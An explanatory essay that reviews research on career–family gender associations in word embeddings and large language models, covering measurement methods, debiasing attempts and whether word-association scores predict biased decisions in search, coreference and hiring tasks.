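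Bailey and colleagues also found an asymmetry that the career–family test would hide. Words for women were closer to traits that people consider feminine than to traits they consider masculine, while words for men were about equally close to both. Similarly, in the GloVe embedding that Wolfe and colleagues analyzed, nearly all the contrast was among the female names. Bailey and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that, in language, men represent people in general and women are a special case. But the asymmetry, like the career–family scores, depends on the baseline. If feminine traits are closer than masculine ones to words for people of either gender, perhaps because they occur more in writing about relationships, a symmetrical stereotype would look asymmetrical.

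Word frequency could also explain some of the result. Bailey and colleagues found that words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in their corpus. They add that a frequency difference would only make some vectors noisier, without skewing the result in one direction. But Valentini and colleagues found such a skew for frequent words in shuffled text, and words such as *people* and *someone* are very frequent.

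Researchers have used the idea of a male default to explain opposite results, which is a further reason for caution. Charlesworth and colleagues found that 76% of 170 traits leaned towards women, and suggest that women, as the exception, get described more often. Bailey and colleagues found that traits were closer to men on average, which they explained by men counting as typical people. Both could be right about their own texts, because the two studies used different corpora and word lists. However, a theory that can explain either result gets little support from one of them. It would need to specify in advance which descriptions writers attach to the exception and which to the default.

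### Whose writing and whose associations

If men write more of the text online, an embedding may reflect men's habits more than women's. Bailey and colleagues tested this with word vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, a field in which most authors are men. Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women, by about as much as in web text. They take this as evidence that male authors alone don't cause the pattern, though they presumed, without measuring, that men wrote a larger share of the medical text than of the web text. Training separate embeddings on texts by men and by women would be a much better test.

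*Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?* (Petreski and Hashim, 2022) compares the Google News embedding with men's and women's answers in a word association game. Participants saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind. Petreski and Hashim measured how far each answer was from its cue in the embedding, using answers from 37,645 people aged roughly 24 to 47. Men's answers were closer, with an average distance of 0.2588 against 0.2620 for women's. Petreski and Hashim conclude that the embedding mainly reflects men's view of the world.

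The difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is only 6% of the standard deviation among people, which was about 0.054. In a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman, the man's answers would be closer to the embedding about 52% of the time. The researchers didn't control for education or first language, and they call the study preliminary. Men may also simply have given more predictable answers. The study didn't look at career and family words. Women showed a slightly stronger career–family association than men on the IAT, so more writing by women wouldn't necessarily weaken the association in text.

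The kind of text may matter more than the author's gender. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) unexpectedly found that biases seemed weaker in embeddings trained on social media. Chaloner and Maldonado's embeddings trained on tweets fit this pattern for most associations, but the career–family association remained strong. Writing habits can therefore change the score considerably, but they need not be its only source.

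### Comparing embeddings with people's beliefs

If embeddings reflect beliefs, they should agree with surveys. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as *boss*, *nurse* and *mother*. Participants rated how old, powerful or good such people usually are, and where they fall between always male and always female. They also rated how strongly each kind of person brings to mind institutions such as family and business. The researchers added ratings from three earlier datasets, then tried to recover the average ratings from twelve public embeddings, using several word lists and formulas.

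The average correlation across these combinations was only 0.32. It was much higher for gender than for race or age, and highest on average for associations with institutions. The correlation depended more on which belief was measured than on which method was used. Embeddings matched the survey ratings most closely where those ratings differed most between kinds of person, as they do for gender.

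Joseph and Morgan also tested individual beliefs, for example whether an embedding places *boy* as younger than other kinds of person. With the best method for each type of belief, the embeddings put 74.9% of such pairs in the right order in the new survey, compared with 50% for guessing. They were nearly perfect for extreme beliefs that almost everyone shares and unreliable for those in the middle. This supports using embeddings to detect a widespread association, such as the one between women and family, but gives less reason to trust small differences between, say, *office* and *business*. The good results for institutions also include easy cases, because *mother* is linked to family by definition.

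The best comparison between beliefs and facts comes from Garg and colleagues' study. According to Durrheim and colleagues, the gender scores of occupations in the Google News vectors accounted for 66% of the variation in crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the jobs were (a correlation of about 0.81), but only 50% of the variation in women's actual share of the jobs (about 0.71).

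The embedding therefore seems to match beliefs somewhat better than facts. But the gap could arise simply because official job categories don't always match everyday words, whereas the crowdworkers rated the words themselves. A more informative analysis would predict the embedding scores from both measures together. If the correlation between the ratings and the actual shares were 0.8, for example, the ratings would get about four times as much weight as the shares. Jobs that people wrongly believe to be mostly male or female would be especially useful for separating the influence of beliefs from that of facts.

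Personality traits cannot be compared with employment figures, but Charlesworth and colleagues found that the gender scores of 23 traits correlated at 0.72 with how often adults had classed the traits as masculine or feminine in a 1975 study. Lewis and Lupyan's correlations of about 0.5 between gender associations in languages and IAT scores also fit the idea that text reflects shared associations, although a common cause could also produce these correlations.

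An embedding can agree with surveys without measuring beliefs directly. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the idea that words get their meaning from the words that appear around them. In the weaker version, a word's meaning correlates with how people use it. In the stronger version, the usage is the meaning, and people learn meanings from it. Nearly all the evidence above requires only the weaker version.

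Arseniev-Koehler also warns that embeddings make a language look more coherent than it is, because they merge all the writers' uses of a word. A corpus in which half the writers link women strongly with family and the other half don't at all may give much the same result as one in which every writer links them moderately. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that a whole society shares a stereotype. Charlesworth and colleagues rely on the consistency of their results across seven collections, but the wide margins of error in those results could hide real differences between the collections.

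Durrheim and colleagues make a more modest claim that fits the method better. They describe embeddings as a measure of the language environment in which people think and act, which can contain associations that nobody believes. They ask, for example, whether *first lady* could get a masculine score because it often appears near *president*. Criticism of a stereotype can also strengthen the association, because an essay objecting that women are expected to put family before career still puts *women* near *family*. The score also cannot show whether writers think that women do care for children or that they should.

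### Where online media differ from the census

Stereotypes about age are easier to check than many others because official statistics record people's ages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age differences between women and men in the workforce.

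Age also has a familiar unit, so researchers can measure the error's size as well as its direction. The team had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names. According to a Nature Asia press release, the women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men. No comparable figure exists for the career–family association, because nobody knows what cosine an accurate text would produce.

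In an article by Dylan Walsh for the University of California, Delecourt calls the age gap a "culture-wide, statistical distortion of reality". The census comparison supports this description of what people see online, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a belief that women in these jobs are young, a preference for pictures of young women, or the choice of who becomes famous. Film stars on IMDb are also a poor sample of workers.

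The study shows that online media can repeat a gender pattern millions of times without a matching pattern in the workforce, so we can't assume that the career–family association is accurate just because it is widespread. An earlier article, *Online images amplify gender bias*, found stronger gender associations in images than in text, after checks for word frequency and different ways of constructing the gender axis.

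### Whether people learn the association from language

Caliskan and colleagues propose that people may acquire prejudices simply by learning a language. They call this a null hypothesis and argue that researchers should rule out that a person was just reproducing patterns absorbed from words before attributing a prejudiced decision to explicit beliefs or institutions. In *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan concedes that such explanations are simplistic and says that this is the point of proposing them.

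The proposal has the advantage of simplicity, because it needs no mechanism beyond ordinary language learning. But a null hypothesis usually states that there is no effect, whereas this one makes a substantial causal claim. Treating it as the default puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks children learn about gender by watching their parents.

The embedding results show that a simple program can extract the association from text, but they don't show that people learn it the same way. The web embedding learned from 840 billion words, which would take more than 10,000 years to read aloud nonstop at 150 words a minute. Children hear far less language, but they can also see who leaves for work and who cooks dinner.

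Charlesworth and colleagues' recordings of young children are closer to the conditions in which people learn. The association appeared in the children's speech but not in their parents' speech to them. If both results are accurate, the children didn't get the association from what their parents said in these conversations. They could have picked it up from television, other conversations or watching adults. The difference between the two scores is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

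Bailey and colleagues argue that children probably learn such patterns from language, because other research shows that children are sensitive to statistical regularities in what they hear. The idea is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

Research on blind people gives better evidence that language can shape beliefs. *Event knowledge in large language models* describes findings that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the incomplete information in sighted people's language. Because blind people can't see the colours, their beliefs seem to reflect both what others say and what they leave out. By contrast, almost everyone can observe gender roles directly. Language might have more influence on beliefs about things people rarely see, such as who sits on a corporation's board.

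An experiment could separate the effect of language from that of observation by using two invented groups. Some participants would read stories in which one group often appears near career words and the other near family words, though no sentence states a difference between them. Others would read the same stories with each group appearing equally often near both kinds of words. If the first set of participants then showed a stronger association on an IAT, the word patterns must have caused it. Varying the number of stories would show how much exposure is needed.

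Even if people learn stereotypes from text, this alone wouldn't preserve them forever. Suppose each generation bases its beliefs half on what it reads, which reflects the previous generation's beliefs, and half on what it sees. If men's and women's roles suddenly became equal, half the association would remain after one generation, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. More generally, if text has a weight of w, the share left after n generations is wⁿ.

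In this model, the association would last indefinitely only if beliefs also kept the roles unequal, for example by affecting who applies for which jobs. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that influence may run both ways, but their correlation between job words and employment can't show that it does. The association's slow decline in English books is consistent with two-way influence, but also with a gradual change in men's and women's roles that writers simply recorded.

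### Accurate averages and unfair judgements

Whether an association is accurate and whether it does harm are separate questions. Princeton CITP's post uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense that covers prejudices, harmless associations such as flowers with pleasantness, and facts such as the gender gap in some occupations. Those facts may result from past injustice. An embedding doesn't distinguish between prejudices, harmless associations and facts, because it learns all three from patterns of word co-occurrence. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) questions whether one word should cover associations with so many possible causes.

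A true average can still be a bad guide to a particular person. The World Bank estimates that 75% of men and 52% of women worldwide are in the labour force. Someone who used this difference to guess that a woman was outside the labour force would be wrong slightly more than half the time, and someone who guessed that a man was in it would be wrong a quarter of the time.

Better information about the person makes the average even less useful. If a woman's application shows ten years of continuous employment, women's average participation in paid work adds almost nothing to what the employer knows about her work history. An employer who still doubts her commitment because women do more childcare on average is treating her unfairly, even though the statistic is correct. Such doubts can also help keep the statistic true, because a woman who doesn't get the job has more time for childcare and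 less reason to pay someone else to do it.

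## What the association does in systems that learn from text

A computer program that learned the career–family association from text could treat people unfairly if it used the association to sort job applications or rank search results, much like an employer who judges a woman by what women do on average. Before language models became standard, many such programs represented words using static embeddings. Experiments give only limited support to researchers' assumption that a high WEAT score is a warning sign that these programs will treat men and women differently.

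### Bias in vectors and bias in decisions

Researchers call a bias intrinsic if they measure it in the vectors, and extrinsic if they measure it in the decisions of a finished system. The WEAT is an intrinsic measure. An extrinsic measure might compare how often a system makes mistakes about women and about men.

A common test uses coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician. The WinoBias dataset pairs sentences like this with versions in which the pronoun has the other gender. If a system finds the right person in 80% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and in 65% of those that don't, its extrinsic bias is 15 percentage points.

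Bias in the vectors can differ from bias in a system's decisions because the system learns from its own training examples how much weight to give each number in a vector. Training can increase the influence of the numbers that separate *he* from *she* if they help with the task, and reduce it if they don't. A strong association in the vectors might therefore have little effect on decisions, and a weak one might have a large effect.

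### An experiment with hundreds of systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the two kinds of bias are correlated, because they knew of no earlier study that had checked. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on Wikipedia or tweets. For the English embeddings, they calculated three WEAT scores, including one for career and family. They then built a system on each embedding, either to resolve coreference in English or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

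To get a range of scores, the team weakened or strengthened the bias in the embeddings. Before training, they deleted selected sentences, always less than 5% of the text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, while deleting sentences like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. After training, they could also adjust the vectors directly, for instance by moving *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst*.

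No relationship held across all the tasks, languages and algorithms. The clearest relationship was in English coreference with word2vec, where higher WEAT scores correlated moderately with larger bias in the system. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, the team found no positive correlation under any conditions.

For English hate speech detection, the team measured the gap in recall, the share of hateful tweets a system catches, between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. Even the direction of the correlation between this gap and the WEAT score depended on how they had changed the embeddings. The correlation was moderately positive when they had adjusted the vectors and moderately negative when they had deleted sentences.

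Even with unmodified embeddings, the choice of algorithm affected the gender gap in precision, the share of flagged tweets that are actually hateful. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the WEAT is still useful for studying human texts, but that engineers should test the finished system for bias.

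### Matching the words to the task

One possible objection to this experiment is that the measures might fail to correlate because they cover different stereotypes. A career–family score concerns words like *salary* and *wedding*, WinoBias concerns physicians and secretaries, and hate speech has little to do with either.

Katô and Miyao tested this in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They used the stereotypically male and female jobs from WinoBias itself as the target words of a WEAT, with *he*, *him*, *she* and *her* as the attribute words. For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets aimed at each gender. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as in the earlier study. The table shows the range of rank correlations between the WEAT score and the system's gender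 bias, across both algorithms and several versions of each extrinsic measure.

| Words used in the WEAT | Coreference | Hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the task's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Career and family words | −0.20 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.22 |

Matching the words produced a strong correlation for coreference but not for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on which job word a system links to a pronoun, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. With the career and family words, the score still predicted almost nothing, so the original finding holds for this association.

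The strong correlation also has a limitation, because the researchers had changed the embeddings by moving the vectors of these same job words or deleting sentences that contained them. Moving *secretary* towards *she* unsurprisingly makes a system more likely to link the two. The experiment shows that changing these vectors changes decisions, but not that ordinary embeddings with higher scores produce more biased systems. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 10 points between stereotypical and other sentences.

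Results from later language models also depend on the test material. An earlier comparison had found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with a system's bias when both used the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but calculated the intrinsic measure on WinoBias instead, where it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the system's bias.

### Gendered language in search results

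Fabris and colleagues tested the effects of biased vectors in search engines. They gave every query and document a gender score by averaging its words' positions on a gender axis, then measured how steeply the scores of the retrieved documents rose with those of the queries. A steep slope means that queries with female-leaning words bring up documents with female-leaning language, and likewise for male-leaning words.

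Some slope is reasonable, because a useful article about osteoporosis will probably mention women. The team therefore used the slope for documents that human assessors had judged relevant, 0.085, as a baseline. They compared it with the slopes of several ranking methods, which they tested on 249 queries and about 528,000 news documents.

| Ranking method | Slope above the baseline |
|---|---|
| Three methods that match keywords | 4% to 11% |
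| Average of the word2vec vectors | 84% |
| Average of the fastText vectors | 46% |
| Neural network MatchPyramid, using word2vec | 6% |
| Neural network DRMM, using word2vec | 28% |

Ranking by averaged vectors strengthened the gender pattern considerably. The two neural networks used the same word2vec vectors but had learned from examples what makes a document relevant, and their slopes were much closer to the baseline. They were also better at finding relevant documents, scoring 0.15 and 0.26 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.07 for averaged word2vec vectors. Few people would therefore choose the method with the strongest gender pattern for a real search engine.

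The measure itself relies on an embedding, which causes some odd results. *Child labor* was among the ten most female-leaning queries, partly because *labor* can also mean giving birth. To check without the gender axis, the team counted names and other words for men and women in the documents. Averaging word2vec vectors favoured documents that mentioned more men than women for male-leaning queries, and the reverse for female-leaning queries. The study didn't test whether such results change what users believe.

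### Removing the gender axis

A seemingly simple remedy is to remove gender from the vectors before anyone uses them. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed calculating a gender axis from ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, then subtracting it from every word that isn't gendered by definition. If g is the axis scaled to length 1, the new vector for a word w is:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the subtraction changes *wedding* from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Its cosine with *he* rises from 0.60 to 0.96, and its cosine with *she* rises from 0.936 to the same value. Doing the same to all the career and family words reduces a career–family score based on *he* and *she* to zero.

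Removing the gender-word axis may not reduce a score based on names to zero. Dev and Phillips found a cosine of 0.81 between that axis and the name axis, so removing it would leave √(1 − 0.81²), or about 59%, of the name axis's length. Career and family words could still differ along what remains.

The more serious problem is that words stay close to their other neighbours after the subtraction. Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that words with similar gender associations still cluster together. This invented example shows how that can happen. The first number is a word's position on the gender axis, and the second reflects whether it appears in texts about care or about machinery.

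| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| *midwife* | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| *welder* | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| *mechanic* | (0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

None of the four words now leans towards *he* or *she*, but the second number still separates stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones. A program that learned from biased hiring decisions could use that number to repeat the bias. Erasing the second number too would remove the difference between nursing and welding, and most systems need that difference.

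Fabris and colleagues found that removing the axis helped only modestly in search, lowering the excess slope for averaged word2vec vectors from 84% to 62%. Removing it from every word, even *she* and *woman*, helped no more. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left this kind of method out of their experiment because they expected it to change the WEAT score without changing a system's decisions.

These results made a low WEAT score look like weak evidence that a system was fair. Meanwhile, language models were replacing static embeddings, so researchers needed a different test.

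### Adapting the test to language models

A language model calculates a new vector for a word each time it appears, so there is no single cosine between *Bill* and *salary*. May and colleagues adapted the WEAT by putting each name or attribute word into simple sentences, such as "This is Amy", and comparing the vectors of the whole sentences. Guo and Caliskan (2021) instead measured words in many contexts, which gives a distribution of effect sizes.

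Both methods require access to a model's vectors, which companies often keep private. The vectors also don't fully determine what a chatbot writes, because companies train chatbots further to avoid offensive answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the answers instead of the vectors.

Their career–family test gives a chatbot two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of seven career words and seven family words. These are the IAT words without *executive* and *cousins*. The chatbot has to write one of the names after each word. The score is:

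score = share of career words given the male name + share of family words given the female name − 1

If Ben gets six of the seven career words and Julia gets three of the seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.29. A perfectly stereotypical answer scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on existing tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Yet it gave most of the career words to men and most of the family words to women. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports average career–family scores for eight models and three wordings of the instructions.

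| Model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.997 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.878 | 0.751 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4 | 0.762 | 0.919 | 0.897 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.115 | 0.443 | 0.355 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.036 | 0.377 | 0.652 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.317 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.112 | 0.053 | 0.062 |

The three highest-scoring models show the association with every wording, but Llama 2 70B's score varies with the wording from almost zero to 0.652. A low score is hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues observed stronger associations in larger models across their tests and suggest that these models retain more complex information. Small models may also be worse at following the instructions, and a model that assigned names at random would average zero without being fair in any useful sense.

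A high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference either. A model that always writes the likelier name scores 1 whether it favours Ben for every career word and Julia for every family word slightly or overwhelmingly. Like the WEAT's d, the score measures how cleanly the words divide but indicates little about the size of the difference. The fourteen choices also affect one another, because a model that has just paired Ben with *salary* and *office* may continue the pattern.

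### From word associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations carry over into decisions. In the career–family version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then recommends who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one.

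All the models except Llama 2 7B showed similar levels of bias in this decision, but their word association scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.945 with the first wording. Llama 2 13B and 70B had almost no measurable association, yet made the stereotypical recommendation about as often as GPT-4 did. For career and family, the association score poorly predicted which models would make biased decisions.

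The researchers found a clearer link within GPT-4, across all the stereotypes they studied. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made the biased choice half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced the second. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word test, so they may not reflect realistic use.

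The workshop task makes it easy for stereotypes to affect the answer, because the model must divide two roles between two people and has no facts about either except those it invents. If it describes Julia as a wedding planner, the stereotype is already in the profile, and the recommendation follows from it. GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

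### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same word test to models with and without this step, 50 times in each condition. The career–family scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
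|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.995 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.989 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.508 | 0.465 |

The association almost disappeared in Claude and fell sharply between the two OpenAI models, while the changes in Gemini and Llama were not significant. The Claude drop is more informative than the OpenAI one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in other ways.

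Reasoning could also reverse a stereotype. In a related test with words such as *dominant* and *submissive*, Claude's score went from 0.703 without reasoning to −0.247 with it, which means it then gave more of the powerful words to women.

To test whether reasoning weakens all learned associations, Apsel and Jones used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, as *cause* often appears near words like *damage*. Reasoning didn't significantly change these associations in any of the models. The researchers suggest that reasoning may instead bring in values that companies have trained the models to follow. A model that detects a gender stereotype might avoid it in its answer but still have the association it learned from text. They caution that a low score might mean less bias, or just a more acceptable answer on this test.

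### Hiring decisions with more information

Real hiring decisions usually involve facts about the applicant, which could reduce an association's effect. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, using Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. The study concerns class instead of gender, but it measures associations and decisions separately in eight recent models.

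When the models had to estimate a person's background from a surname alone, seven of the eight rated people with elite surnames as significantly more likely to have high status than people with common surnames. The gap reached 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models also scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed between versions.

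The surnames made little difference to these decisions. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero and at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise, but none showed a large advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to settle whether the two are related, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The small effects on decisions are firmer evidence than this correlation.

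These results are compatible with the workshop experiment. Bai and colleagues asked a model to choose between two people with little relevant information, while Abdullah X gave models relevant evidence and had them score each candidate separately. An association may have the most influence when a model has little other information or has to compare people. Names can still matter in hiring tasks. Abdullah X cites work by An and colleagues (2024) in which changing applicants' names altered acceptance patterns by race, ethnicity and gender, and the differences varied with the prompt's wording.

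A model could also treat groups unequally without having learned a stereotype about them from text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new biases as they try out different choices. A low career–family score would not rule out this kind of bias.

A direct test for career and family would use job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and whether they mention children. Researchers could compare how much mentioning children changes Julia's rating and Ben's, first with a detailed work history and then with a sparse one. They would need to measure word associations in separate conversations so that neither task could influence the other. If mentioning children lowered Julia's rating more than Ben's, the system would be treating mothers and fathers unequally, whatever its association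 score.
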